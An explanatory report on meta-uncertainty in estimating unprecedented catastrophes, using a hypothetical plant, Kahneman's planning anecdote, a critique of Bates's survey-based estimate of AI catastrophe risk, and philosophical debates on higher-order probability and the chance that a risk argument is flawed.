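# Meta-uncertainty in estimates of catastrophic risk

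## What meta-uncertainty is

Meta-uncertainty is doubt about how someone arrived at an estimate and how much to trust that method. It matters most for catastrophes that have never happened, because their estimated probabilities come from arguments and can't be checked against a historical record.

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to build a type of plant that has never operated anywhere. In a safety report, its engineers estimate the chance of a disastrous leak at one in a million per year. A leak happens only if the inner vessel, the outer vessel and the emergency vents all fail in the same year. The engineers give each failure a one in a hundred chance, assume the three are independent, and multiply the probabilities. A town councillor who has to vote on the plant reads the estimate and must decide what to believe about the risk.

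In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine someone reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They call it naïve to accept the figure as it stands, because it holds only if the argument behind it is sound.

### The figure and the doubts about it

One in a million is a degree of belief here, not a count, since the plant has never run. Someone who holds it expects the leak about as strongly as they would expect to draw the one marked ticket from a drum of a million. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article that turns an argument about catastrophe from advanced AI into a working probability model, states that a subjective probability sums up what a person knows and that there is no correct value out in the world for it to match. Two people who know different things can therefore hold different probabilities without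 either being mistaken. The probability that an analysis gives to the event itself, here one in a million, is called the *first-order probability*.

The councillor might first doubt the inputs. Perhaps the engineers tested the inner vessel only briefly, and its true failure rate is nearer one in thirty than one in a hundred, which would raise the answer to about three in a million. This is *parameter uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the values of quantities in a model, taking the model's structure as given. *Model uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a site for people who study how to do the most good, gives a more everyday example, the number of malaria cases that a charity prevents per bednet. An analyst can handle this uncertainty by replacing the single number with a range and carrying the range through the calculation.

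Suppose that an earthquake would crack both vessels at once. The engineers multiplied the failure rates as though the two failures were independent. If the vessels always fail together, a leak requires only that joint failure and the stuck vents, so its chance is one in ten thousand, a hundred times the reported figure. Refining the three failure rates would not reveal the mistake, because it lies in how the calculation combines them. *Model uncertainty* is uncertainty about which structure adequately describes the case.

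Ord and colleagues apply a similar distinction to a real kind of calculation, the chance that a particular asteroid hits the Earth. The positions, velocities and masses of the bodies are parameters. Whether the calculation can ignore their internal structure, or leave out the Sun and the other planets, is a question about the model. A model's margin of error doesn't account for doubt about the model itself, because the margin depends on the same assumptions as the central estimate. An example in the EA Forum entry is the financial crisis of 2007, before which many investors relied on models that assumed a stable economy.

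Suppose the councillor sends the report back, and the engineers widen their ranges and add the earthquake. Revisions like these can't answer some questions. How often do similar analyses of similar plants leave out the thing that later goes wrong? Should the history of other new industrial plants count for more than the engineers' diagram, and if so, which history? These questions are examples of *meta-uncertainty*, which *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* defines as uncertainty about the factors that drive first-order uncertainty. The article's examples are how reliable long-term forecasts are and how much weight to give two rival ways of forecasting, the inside view and the outside view.

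The factors are the model, the set of past cases chosen for comparison, the reliability of the method, and the weight that each of these deserves. Model uncertainty is thus the part of meta-uncertainty closest to the calculation. The rest needs its own name because, as Ord and colleagues object, the usual division into parameters and models leaves out arithmetic errors and failures of the background theory. They add that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed. That would take a further argument at a higher level, which is what the prefix "meta" refers to.

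### The inside view and the outside view

Much of the councillor's difficulty lies in choosing between two ways of forecasting. The standard account of them concerns a textbook that ran late. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum in judgment and decision making. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

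He then asked the team's expert on curricula, Seymour Fox, to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch and to picture them at the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent of them had never finished, and that all the ones he could recall finishing had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average compared with the others.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo published the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), a paper on why decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. In the passage, which the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces, they round Fox's 40 percent up to "an even chance of failure". The team neither disputed the forecast nor acted on it. The team finished about eight years later, after the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book.

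*Beware the 'inside view'*, a later retelling by Kahneman, adds that the forecast on Fox's own slip of paper had agreed with everyone else's. He knew how the other teams had fared, but he had not connected that knowledge with his forecast until somebody asked. Like his colleagues, he had reasoned from the number of chapters to write and the time the first two had taken, perhaps adding a few months for safety. But the first chapters were easier than the later ones, and the team's commitment was probably at its peak. No one could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and troubles with the bureaucracy that delayed the work. Each was too improbable to plan for, but the chance that something of the kind would happen was high. The other teams' completion times already included such delays, so Fox could use those times without identifying any particular cause.

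The *inside view* is an estimate reasoned from the details and causal mechanism of the case at hand. The *outside view* is an estimate taken from how often the event occurred in a class of comparable cases, called the *reference class*. Kahneman treats the outside view as a "baseline prediction" that one then adjusts. Someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York should guess that her height is the average for women in the city, and should guess higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. Fox's remark that Kahneman's team was a little below average called for a similar adjustment, to a forecast slightly worse than the already grim baseline.

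The story is weak evidence, as Kahneman concedes. Fox was relying on memory and on however many teams came to mind. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's range and the eight years that followed "surely a fluke", and it should not count in favour of the method. The case for the outside view has to rest on general grounds and on a proper choice of reference class, which is a hard problem. For the plant, the inside view is the multiplication through two vessels and a set of vents. An outside view would be based on how often other industrial plants had disasters on this scale when their kind was new.

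### How the terms widened

On internet forums about forecasting and the risks of AI, both terms have come to cover much more. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists what he has heard people call an outside view: reference classes, extrapolation of trends, averages over several methods, corrections for a suspected bias, deference to expert surveys or markets, and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. He adds that people sometimes pass off loose analogies to a few cases as reference-class forecasting. His list for the inside view includes detailed causal models, professional expertise, and vivid imagining. It also includes deference to a trusted few, whereas deference to the many is on the outside-view list. Both lists include a well-known model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of when transformative AI will arrive.

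Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" he encounters involve a reference class. He bases this on remembered conversations, so the fraction deserves little trust. His complaint, which doesn't depend on the fraction, is that other methods share the label and so benefit from the good reputation of reference-class forecasting. When he asks people what they mean by calling something unlikely "on the outside view", some describe a data set and others say only that it struck them as weird. He recommends dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the specific method instead.

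Some readers disagreed. One replied that people misuse "truth" and "entropy" too, and that it is enough to ask a speaker what they mean. Another defended the broad lists, arguing that the items on each do have something in common, since people look for patterns when they take the outside view and for mechanisms when they take the inside view. Kokotajlo allows that the items may have something in common, but sees no good evidence that this helps anyone judge how far to trust a conclusion.

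For estimates of risk, his argument is the stronger one. A second person can check a frequency in a reference class by counting again. Extrapolating a trend requires a reason to think it will continue, and deferring to others is only as reliable as their judgment. These methods fail in different ways, and a shared label hides the differences. From here on, this report therefore uses the two terms only in their narrow sense from the curriculum story, and refers to trends, analogies and deference by name.

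The forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* gives an "inside-view" probability of 42.22 percent for a catastrophe from AI and an "all-things-considered" probability of 17.42 percent. Both figures are higher than in the author's previous estimate, partly because of new evidence about AI but mostly because of a change of method. The author decided that the earlier way of discounting the inside view was "completely wrong" and that it had lowered the estimated risk by more than a factor of ten. A correction that large suggests the estimates are less precise than their two decimal places imply, and almost all of it concerns meta-uncertainty.

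### What "unprecedented" removes

Fox could answer Kahneman's question because other teams had existed. The plant has no predecessors and no count of leaks. Someone estimating the probability of an unprecedented event has no frequency to start from or to check the finished estimate against.

The second loss is the track record that shows which forecasters to trust. Someone who forecasts rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts anyone can count how often it rained when the forecast was 80 percent. Forecasters who do badly by this measure lose credibility, which is one reason two meteorologists seldom give 15 and 80 percent for the same afternoon. Such gaps are common among experts on AI catastrophe, according to *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, and where the events have no precedent there is no obvious way to judge which expert is more credible.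 Lohn (2026) observes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts' best guesses then have to stand in for evidence.

Kokotajlo opens his post with an unnamed writer's argument that any attempt to understand an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise of AI with general abilities at or above the human level) must use the outside view, because nobody has ever seen one. He answers that this is exactly backwards, since the outside view would be far more useful if there had been many takeoffs. He is plainly right in the narrow sense of the term. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that human extinction through AI is so unlike anything in the past that no inductive method can estimate its probability. It argues that earlier breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative insight, but no probability reliable enough to justify a policy.

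However, precedent comes in degrees. Novel government programmes and new kinds of business also lack it. So, in a way, did the curriculum in the story, since Kahneman had asked Fox about teams that built one "where none existed before". The project was new if described narrowly, but Fox based his forecast on a wider description under which it was ordinary. The councillor can try the same approach with "industrial plants of a new kind", but she cannot tell from the record whether that class is the right one.

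### Other uses of the word

"Meta-uncertainty" has no settled meaning across fields. *Expanding the Uncertainty Toolkit for Risk Analysis* (2025), a paper for a joint conference of safety and risk researchers, uses "metauncertainty" only for the third of three levels. It starts from the definition of risk in the international standard ISO 31000, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", and infers that first-order uncertainty analysis is the same as risk assessment. Second-order analysis deals with the uncertainty that remains after the assessment, and includes how people communicate, manage and govern the risk. Metauncertainty is doubt about the risk paradigm, the whole framework within which analysts think about risk. Many of the councillor's questions about the engineers' method would probably belong to the second level here.

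*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a paper on reasoning under uncertainty, uses the term in a sense closer to the one adopted here. It defines meta-uncertainty as uncertainty about how precise one's own prior is, the prior being what one believed before the evidence came in. It distinguishes this from chance with known odds, doubt about which member of a known family of distributions applies, and ignorance that more information would cure. The paper equates meta-uncertainty with Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. One of its examples is predicting a non-recurrent event with no historical analogue. Its definition also requires that further evidence not cleanly resolve the doubt. The sense used here is broader, because a study of how often a method has failed can reduce meta-uncertainty about that method.

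Psychologists use "meta-uncertainty" to mean the noise in a person's estimate of how noisy their own judgment is. Plate, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, asked 128 people to make simple choices, such as which way a striped pattern was tilted, and to report how confident they were. In the model they fitted to the answers, a person's confidence depends on this estimate. The noisier the estimate, the less the person's reported confidence indicates how reliable their choices are.

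*A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also uses the term in another sense, besides the definition quoted earlier. Several reviewers had given probabilities for the steps of the argument that the article models. The article fits a curve to the spread of their answers and calls this curve meta-uncertainty too. The curve gives *second-order probabilities*, which are probabilities assigned to possible values of a first-order probability. The spread is convenient to compute, but it measures disagreement, which can be small while doubt about the method is large. If five engineers trained in the same school all put the probability of a leak at the plant at about one in a million, their answers have hardly any spread, but the councillor still does not know whether their shared method has ever worked on a new kind of plant.

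## How it differs from parameter uncertainty

The engineers can widen the range of every number in their safety report and still leave most of the councillor's questions unanswered. A formula that averages twice shows why. Let X be the catastrophe, M a model of how it could come about, and θ (theta) the values of that model's parameters. Then:

P(X) = sum over all models M of (weight of M × average over θ of P(X | M, θ))

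The innermost term, P(X | M, θ), is the probability of the catastrophe if model M is right and its parameters have the values θ. The analyst averages this term over the plausible values of θ, giving more weight to the more likely values, and does the same for every other model on the list. The analyst then averages the results across models, weighting each model by the probability that it describes the case. These weights add up to one. The first average accounts for parameter uncertainty, while meta-uncertainty concerns which models are on the list and how much weight each one gets.

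Suppose the plant's engineers now think the inner vessel's failure rate is equally likely to be one in a hundred or one in thirty. The average probability of a leak within their model rises from one in a million to about 2.2 in a million. But the councillor gives a weight of one tenth to the model in which an earthquake cracks both vessels at once and the chance of a leak is 100 in a million. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 2.2 plus 0.1 × 100, or about 12 in a million, of which ten come from a model that the engineers' report did not include.

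The councillor could also add a model that doesn't describe a mechanism, such as the record of other new industrial plants. Its P(X | M) is the frequency of disasters in that record. The councillor then decides how far to trust the inside view against the outside view by choosing how much weight to give each model.

### One shared error

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and an analyst gives each step a 50 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the six probabilities gives a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe.

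The analyst is unsure of the 50 percent estimate for each step. The right figure could be 30 or 70 percent with equal probability, and the errors in different steps are independent. Some combinations of errors give a much higher answer than 1.6 percent and others a much lower one, but the mean is still 1.6 percent. This is because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages, and the average for each step is still 50 percent.

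Now suppose that a single error affects all six steps. Perhaps the analyst has misjudged how careful the operators are, and their care matters at every step. Then either all six figures should be 30 percent, which gives a product of 0.07 percent, or all six should be 70 percent, which gives 11.8 percent. The mean of those two is 5.9 percent, nearly four times the original answer, although the average for each step hasn't moved. The high case raises the product by about ten percentage points, while the low case can lower it by only about one and a half, because a probability cannot fall below zero. The gap grows quickly with the size of the error:

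| Each step is equally likely to be | Mean with independent errors | Mean with one shared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% or 60% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 30% or 70% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| 20% or 80% | 1.6% | 13.1% |

A shared error can make the analyst misjudge several steps at once, even when the steps are physically separate. The earthquake at the plant is different because it makes the failures themselves more likely to happen together.

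An analyst who knew about the shared error could include it in the inner average by drawing all six figures together instead of separately, and it would then count as parameter uncertainty. But whether to draw them together or separately is a choice about the model's structure, which the analyst has to make before the first calculation. An analyst who can't tell which is right has two models on the list. Weighting them equally gives an overall answer of about 3.7 percent, halfway between 1.6 and 5.9 percent.

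More computing power does not reveal an error that the parameter estimates share. Analysts usually estimate the inner average with a simulation that draws a value for each parameter, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. In the six-step case with independent draws, 5,000 runs would put the mean at about 1.6 percent, give or take 0.05 percentage points. Half a million runs would shrink that margin to a tenth of its size, but the margin measures only how far the simulation might be from the model's own mean. Because every run draws the six figures separately, no run contains the shared error, and adding runs brings the result closer to 1.6 percent even if the right answer is 5.9 percent. To find the error, analysts have to look outside the simulation, for instance by checking whether people who give a low figure for one step tend to give low figures for the others.

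The direction of the mistake also depends on how the events combine. If any one of the six events were enough to cause the catastrophe, independent 50 percent chances would give a 98.4 percent probability of catastrophe, and the shared error would lower this to 94.1 percent. So an analyst can't correct for shared errors by adding a standard safety margin to every result.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

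In the essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates carried out a parameter analysis of this kind to estimate how likely an out-of-control AGI is to cause a catastrophe once AGI has been invented. Bates searched two internet forums for models that divide the path to such a catastrophe into explicit steps with probabilities, and found eleven, but ten of them were reviewers' figures for the eleventh, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Bates therefore used an adapted version of Carlsmith's six steps, which run from strong incentives to build AGI, through the difficulty of making it safe, to the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

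Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step, assuming that the previous steps had happened. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The lowest average was 57 percent, for the step in which an AI's power grows until it disempowers nearly everyone, and the highest was 97 percent, for the step about incentives. The product of the six averages is 18.7 percent.

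Bates objected that this calculation ignores the spread of the answers. Instead, a program picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the picks, and repeated this 5,000 times. Each product represented the risk in one possible world. The risk was below 3 percent in just over half of these worlds and at least 50 percent in about 5 percent of them. Bates summarised the results as 1.6 percent. One low pick is enough to make a product small, and high picks can't offset it because multiplying by a probability never raises the product.

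The technique comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Bates explains it with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion civilisations or none besides our own. The expected number of other civilisations is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none, so seeing no sign of them should not be surprising.

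The essay drew detailed criticism, much of it in the comments on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*. Several readers disputed the figure of 1.6 percent. Bates had obtained it by converting each simulated probability to odds, averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back to a probability, a method called *log-odds pooling*. The ordinary average of the same probabilities, called *linear pooling* when it combines several estimates, was 9.65 percent. One reader pointed out that the simulation gave a 7.6 percent chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35 percent. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 percent, to the probability of catastrophe, so the total cannot be 1.6 percent.

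Another reader illustrated the point with a bet. Suppose your chance of winning is either 1 percent or 49 percent, and you have no idea which. Pressing a button earns you $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. The ordinary average of the two chances is 25 percent, and at that probability pressing the button gains $5 on average. Log-odds pooling gives about 9 percent, at which pressing would lose money on average. If you relied on that figure, you would turn down a good bet, because half the time your chance of winning is 49 percent.

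Bates replied that both averages only summarize a distribution, which matters more than either. Log-odds pooling is also defensible when several forecasters have each estimated the same probability, but nobody forecast the simulated worlds, since each mixes the answers of up to six people. If each world is a way reality might be, as Bates describes them, the laws of probability require the ordinary average. The bet and the 2.7 percent floor both seem to be decisive reasons to use it.

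In a further comment, a reader predicted that the ordinary average of the simulated products would match the product of the ordinary averages for the six steps, so nobody needed a simulation to find it. Bates checked and got 9.74 percent, against 9.65 percent from the simulation, and attributed the small difference to missing answers. This is the rule from the six-step example, in which independent errors leave the mean unchanged. The 18.7 percent was higher only because Bates had used log-odds pooling for the steps too. That method pulls an average towards whichever extreme many of the answers lie near, so it raised the averages for the steps, where many answers were near 100 percent, and lowered the average of the products, where many were near zero. The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent therefore comes from the choice of average and the stage at which Bates applied it, and allowing for the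 spread of the answers did not by itself reduce the risk.

The method also draws each step without regard to the others, which Bates concedes makes it "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". If an AGI turned out to be a detailed simulation of a human brain, for example, that might affect both when it arrives and how easy it is to make safe. The survey answers also contain signs of a shared error. Bates reported that five people gave exactly one answer below 10 percent, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. Three people therefore gave three or more low answers, whereas about 0.3 would be expected if the nineteen low answers had fallen at random among the 42 respondents. Some respondents were optimistic about several steps at once. A program that takes each step from a different respondent separates low answers that came from the same person, and likewise high ones, so it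 understates the mean.

Bates accepted that there was some correlation but thought it too slight to change the conclusion that low-risk worlds are more likely. That conclusion is also sensitive to a few respondents' answers. Removing the most extreme tenth of the answers to each step, as a reader suggested, raised the 1.6 percent to about 7 percent. Bates acknowledged that the essay had overlooked this limitation.

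### What the list leaves out

Other critics accepted the arithmetic but not the six steps. One of them argued that any model that multiplies many probabilities tends to give a low answer, and that people who fill in such a survey often stay near 50 percent or forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. This critic expected a survey built on a model with many separate routes to catastrophe to give a far higher figure, and considered that just as bad. The critic proposed collecting several models, asking people how much weight each deserves, analysing each with Bates's method and averaging the results by weight, which is the layered formula in words.

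Bates agreed that the essay treats the structure as fixed, and called a study of structural uncertainty a valuable next step. The essay does contain one small test of structure, in which Bates merged some of the steps to leave four. Very low-risk worlds became somewhat less common, and the summary figure hardly changed. But a model with four steps in a row belongs to the same family as one with six, so the test provides little evidence about models in which the catastrophe has many independent causes.

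Bates answered that those who believe in many routes should publish their own model, since Carlsmith's was the only one available with numbers in it. This is a reasonable complaint about the field, but it doesn't justify giving Carlsmith's model a weight of one, which is what an analysis does when it uses no other model. Some model structures are easier to write down than others, but that isn't evidence that they are correct.

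The nuclear industry has dealt with incomplete lists of hazards for decades. NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments of nuclear plants, distinguishes parameter uncertainty, model uncertainty and *completeness uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about contributions to the risk that the assessment leaves out. If analysts know about an omission, such as when an assessment covers a reactor at full power but not during shutdown, they can extend the assessment or put an upper limit on what the missing part could add. They can't do this for a hazard that nobody has thought of, so regulators also rely on safety margins and several layers of protection to keep the plant's safety from depending on the calculation alone.

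In the layered formula, the analyst could add a known omission to the list of models, but an unknown one has no entry. The weights on the listed models still add up to one, so the formula in effect gives every unlisted possibility a weight of zero. The councillor's figure of 12 in a million has the same defect, because she had thought of an earthquake but not of whatever else might crack two vessels at once. Her list also omits the errors of arithmetic and background theory that Ord and colleagues point out.

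### The collapse objection

A reader of Bates's essay raised a more basic difficulty. If you think there is a 40 percent chance that a candidate's probability of re-election is 70 percent, and a 60 percent chance that it is 45 percent, then your overall probability that the candidate is re-elected is 0.4 × 70 plus 0.6 × 45, or 55 percent. The two layers reduce to one number, so it is hard to see what the second layer adds.

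The statistician Leonard Savage objected in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that anyone who spreads second-order probabilities over a first-order one can take the average and use it as a single probability. He added that a second layer seems to invite a third, and so on without end. Pearl, in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987), puts the objection in terms of betting. On a single event, a rational person with two layers of belief bets exactly like a person with one. If you suspect that a coin made in a gambler's basement is biased but don't know which way, you can only take the average and bet on the next toss as though the coin were fair.

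*Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, generalises the objection. Kyburg shows that one can always replace higher-order probabilities with an ordinary probability distribution over several things at once, such as the coin's bias and the result of the toss. On this view, ordinary probability can already express everything the second layer does.

One can test the objection by comparing two people who both put the chance of an accident at 1 percent each time a machine runs. Anna knows that the chance is 1 percent, as she might know the odds in a fair lottery. Ben is unsure of the chance, and his belief follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution. Its mean is 1 percent, but it leaves about one chance in twenty that the true figure is above 3 percent, and nearly one in ten that it is below 0.1 percent. In effect, Ben believes what someone would whose evidence amounts to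 one accident in a hundred runs.

Anna and Ben should accept exactly the same bets on the next run, as Savage and Pearl say, but not on the next hundred runs. Over a hundred runs, Anna's probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, while Ben's is 50 percent. Both expect one accident on average, but in Ben's case the accidents bunch together. If the machine is worse than he thinks, there will probably be several, and if it is better, there will probably be none. Ben's probability of no accident is therefore higher than Anna's.

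Anna and Ben also respond differently to new evidence. If the first run ends in an accident, Anna still says 1 percent, because she already knew the chance and regards the accident as bad luck. Ben's evidence now amounts to two accidents in 101 runs, so his estimate rises to about 2 percent. If the first hundred runs instead passed without an accident, Ben's estimate would fall to 0.5 percent and Anna's would still be 1 percent.

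The blog post *Foundations of Higher Order Probability* (2010) makes a similar reply using a bag of coins. Half the coins land heads one time in three, and the rest two times in three. If you draw a new coin before every flip, heads will come up half the time in the long run. If you draw one coin and keep it, the long-run frequency will be either a third or two thirds, and you will gradually learn which by flipping it. The single figure of one half and the pair of possible figures don't conflict, because they describe different experiments. Ben is like someone who has drawn one coin and has to keep it.

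Kyburg could describe Ben's belief without a second layer by writing out the joint probabilities for all hundred runs, but no one could reconstruct them from the 1 percent figure alone. The collapse objection therefore shows that the second layer isn't needed to write down the belief or to decide a single bet, but not that the information in it is useless.

The objection also does not justify averaging early. The six-step example has only one event, the catastrophe, and its final probability is a single number, as Savage would want. But an analyst who first averages each step to 50 percent and then multiplies will get 1.6 percent, when the correct figure under a shared error is 5.9 percent. The analyst has to keep the second layer until the end of the calculation because the errors interact along the way. This seems the more important reply for a catastrophe that can happen only once, since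 there is no series of accidents to learn from.

The objection is partly right, because a single probability can be split into layers in endlessly many ways, and some splits are useless. A critic of Bates illustrates this with a series of urns from which you have a 10 percent chance overall of drawing a dangerous ball. You could equally well describe this as an even chance of facing a 9.9 or a 10.1 percent risk, an even chance of facing a 1 or a 19 percent risk, or a 10 percent chance of near-certain disaster with almost no risk otherwise. Each description suggests a different gain from intervening. Pearl reports a warning from the statistician Bruno de Finetti that a clever choice of conditions can give any probability any spread.

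A second-order probability therefore means little unless someone specifies what varies. Bates gives the example of a house with about a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. A builder then mentions that a careless electrician named Smith wired some of the houses in the area. If Smith wired this one, the chance is 50 percent, and if not, it is 1 percent. This split is useful because the owner can find out who did the wiring and would act differently depending on the answer. No such fact distinguishes the simulated worlds in Bates's essay. Another critic noted that the survey would record the same 50 percent from a respondent who thinks the outcome depends on a coin toss in 2040 as it might from one who thinks the problem is either very easy or very hard.

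### Resilience and the weight of evidence

Anna's and Ben's probabilities differ in what philosophers call *resilience*, which is how little one expects a probability to move when new evidence arrives. Anna's 1 percent is perfectly resilient to the machine's record, and Ben's is not. The economist John Maynard Keynes drew a related distinction in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) between the probability of a conclusion and the *weight of evidence* behind it. New evidence adds weight whether it raises or lowers the probability.

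Weight and resilience usually grow together, but resilience can fall as weight increases. Pearl imagines learning for certain that the maker of the suspect coin tried to load it, without learning which way. You now have more evidence and your probability of heads is still 50 percent, but you should be less sure of it because the next few tosses could change it a lot. The councillor would be in the same position if she learned that the engineers had altered their test results, without learning in which direction.

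Pearl accepts that confidence matters but argues that an ordinary model already contains it, so a second layer is unnecessary. He measures confidence by how much an estimate would change depending on how the facts behind it, which he calls contingencies, turned out. In one of his examples, a football team's chance of winning depends on whether its star player is suspended, whether the field is dry and whether the players will get a bonus. The overall chance is 53 percent, but it would range from 40 to 70 percent as these three facts varied, with a standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, of 7.8 percentage points. Then a committee member says that the star will play, and the weather bureau forecasts rain. The chance rises only slightly, to 55.6 percent, but the estimate is more secure because the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points.

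Pearl counts as contingencies only the possible causes of an event and the causes of whatever one has already observed. To see why he excludes the event's consequences, suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if a coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would make you certain that the coin landed heads, but the bell's existence gives you no reason to doubt that the coin is fair.

He also warns against mistaking a lack of new evidence for a reason to be confident. Suppose 10 percent of the patients at a clinic have stomach cancer. A doctor will usually want to ask a particular patient many questions before acting on that figure. If the patient refuses to answer, the estimate stays at 10 percent, but the doctor has no more reason to trust it than before. Similarly, an estimate of the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe can stay the same for decades simply because nothing has happened that could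 test it, which does not make the estimate resilient.

Hansson (2009), in *Measuring Uncertainty*, proposes ways to quantify the difference between Anna and Ben. He takes the first-order probability to be an objective chance, a fact about the coin or the machine, and the second-order probability to be someone's degree of belief about that chance. He argues that because these are different kinds of thing, there is no need for a third layer. He does not address how to make decisions under such uncertainty.

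His example is a coin found among the belongings of a dead cardsharp. There is a one-quarter probability that it always lands tails, a one-quarter probability that it always lands heads, and a one-half probability that it is fair. The overall chance of heads is 50 percent. One kind of measure describes how widely the possible chances spread around that average. Hansson's mean square deviation is the variance of the possible chances divided by the largest variance they could have with the same average. For the cardsharp's coin, this is 0.125 divided by 0.25, or 0.5. A coin known to be fair scores 0, and one known to have either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, scores 1.

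The other kind of measure concerns how readily one would revise the estimate. Suppose the cardsharp's coin lands heads. It can't be the coin that always lands tails, and the double-headed coin has become more likely. The best estimate of the coin's chance of heads on that toss is now 75 percent. Had it landed tails, the estimate would have been 25 percent. Hansson calls the gap between these two revised figures the *robustness measure*, a confusing name, since a larger gap means a less robust estimate. Here the gap is 0.5, the same as the mean square deviation, which measures how widely the belief is spread out. He proves that the two measures always agree when people revise their beliefs by the usual rule of probability.

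Hansson also applies this kind of revision to unique events. An accident that everybody thought extremely unlikely can be put down to bad luck, but investigators more often conclude that it was probably more likely than people had thought. Hansson considers such revisions reasonable because the accident is evidence of how dangerous the situation was, though some psychologists have dismissed them as hindsight bias. However, the revisions depend on the event having had an objective chance of happening. As a commenter on Bates's essay observed, it is doubtful that an AI catastrophe has one in the way a coin toss does. Hansson mentions that the first-order probability can instead be read as the one we would hold if we had certain further information. That reading fits the councillor's case better, provided she can say what the information would be.

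For rare events, the scale of these measures can mislead. Anna correctly scores 0 because she knows the chance. Ben scores only about 0.01, because an accident would move his estimate to just under 2 percent and a run without one would leave it just under 1 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1, he looks almost as certain as Anna and far more certain than the owner of the cardsharp's coin. Yet a single accident would double his estimate, while one toss raises the estimate for the coin only by half. When probabilities are small, the ratio of the revised estimate to the old one is a better guide to how much doubt there is about the estimate.

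## The chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong

The councillor cannot put an unknown mistake on her list of models, but she can add one entry for the possibility that the engineers' argument is wrong for any reason. She then needs to estimate the chance that the argument is wrong and the chance of a leak if it is. Ord and colleagues worked out what follows from this in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2010.

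Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. An analysis can only supply P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), and the rules of probability connect the two:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first product is the reported figure, reduced slightly because the argument may be unsound. The second is the probability that the argument is unsound, P(not A), multiplied by the *fallback probability*, P(X | not A), which is the probability of the event if the argument is unsound.

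A report might put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader thinks the catastrophe would be very unlikely even if the argument were flawed, and puts its probability in that case at one in a thousand too. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, while the probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is only about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

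Even if an analysis concludes that X is impossible, so that P(X | A) is zero, the same two guesses still give a probability of one in a million. Physicists at Los Alamos in the 1940s considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calls their case against it convincing. But the physicists also described P(not A), without giving it a number, when they noted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had allowed for, in which case their conclusions might not apply.

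The correction matters only when the estimated probability is small and the stakes are large. Adding 0.001 percentage points to a risk of 10 percent makes almost no difference, but adding it to a risk of 0.001 percent doubles the risk. An extra one in a million chance is worth considering if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The *theory* is the general background, such as Newton's account of gravity. The *model* applies the theory to the case, for instance to one asteroid and the Earth. The *calculation* gets a number out of the model. If T, M and C stand for the theory being adequate, the model being adequate and the calculation being correct, then:

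P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

A theory or model is adequate if it is accurate enough for its purpose. Newton's theory, for example, is adequate for most asteroids but not for electrons in an atom. If there is a 1 percent chance that the theory is inadequate, a 2 percent chance that the model is inadequate given an adequate theory, and a 0.5 percent chance of an error in the calculation, the argument has about a 3.5 percent chance of being flawed.

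Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. From the Earth's temperature and the rate at which heat travels through rock, he estimated an age of 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true figure. Nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which generates heat inside the Earth, so Kelvin could have widened the range of every input without finding the mistake. A geologist who left out radioactive heat today would be making an error in the model, because the theory now includes it.

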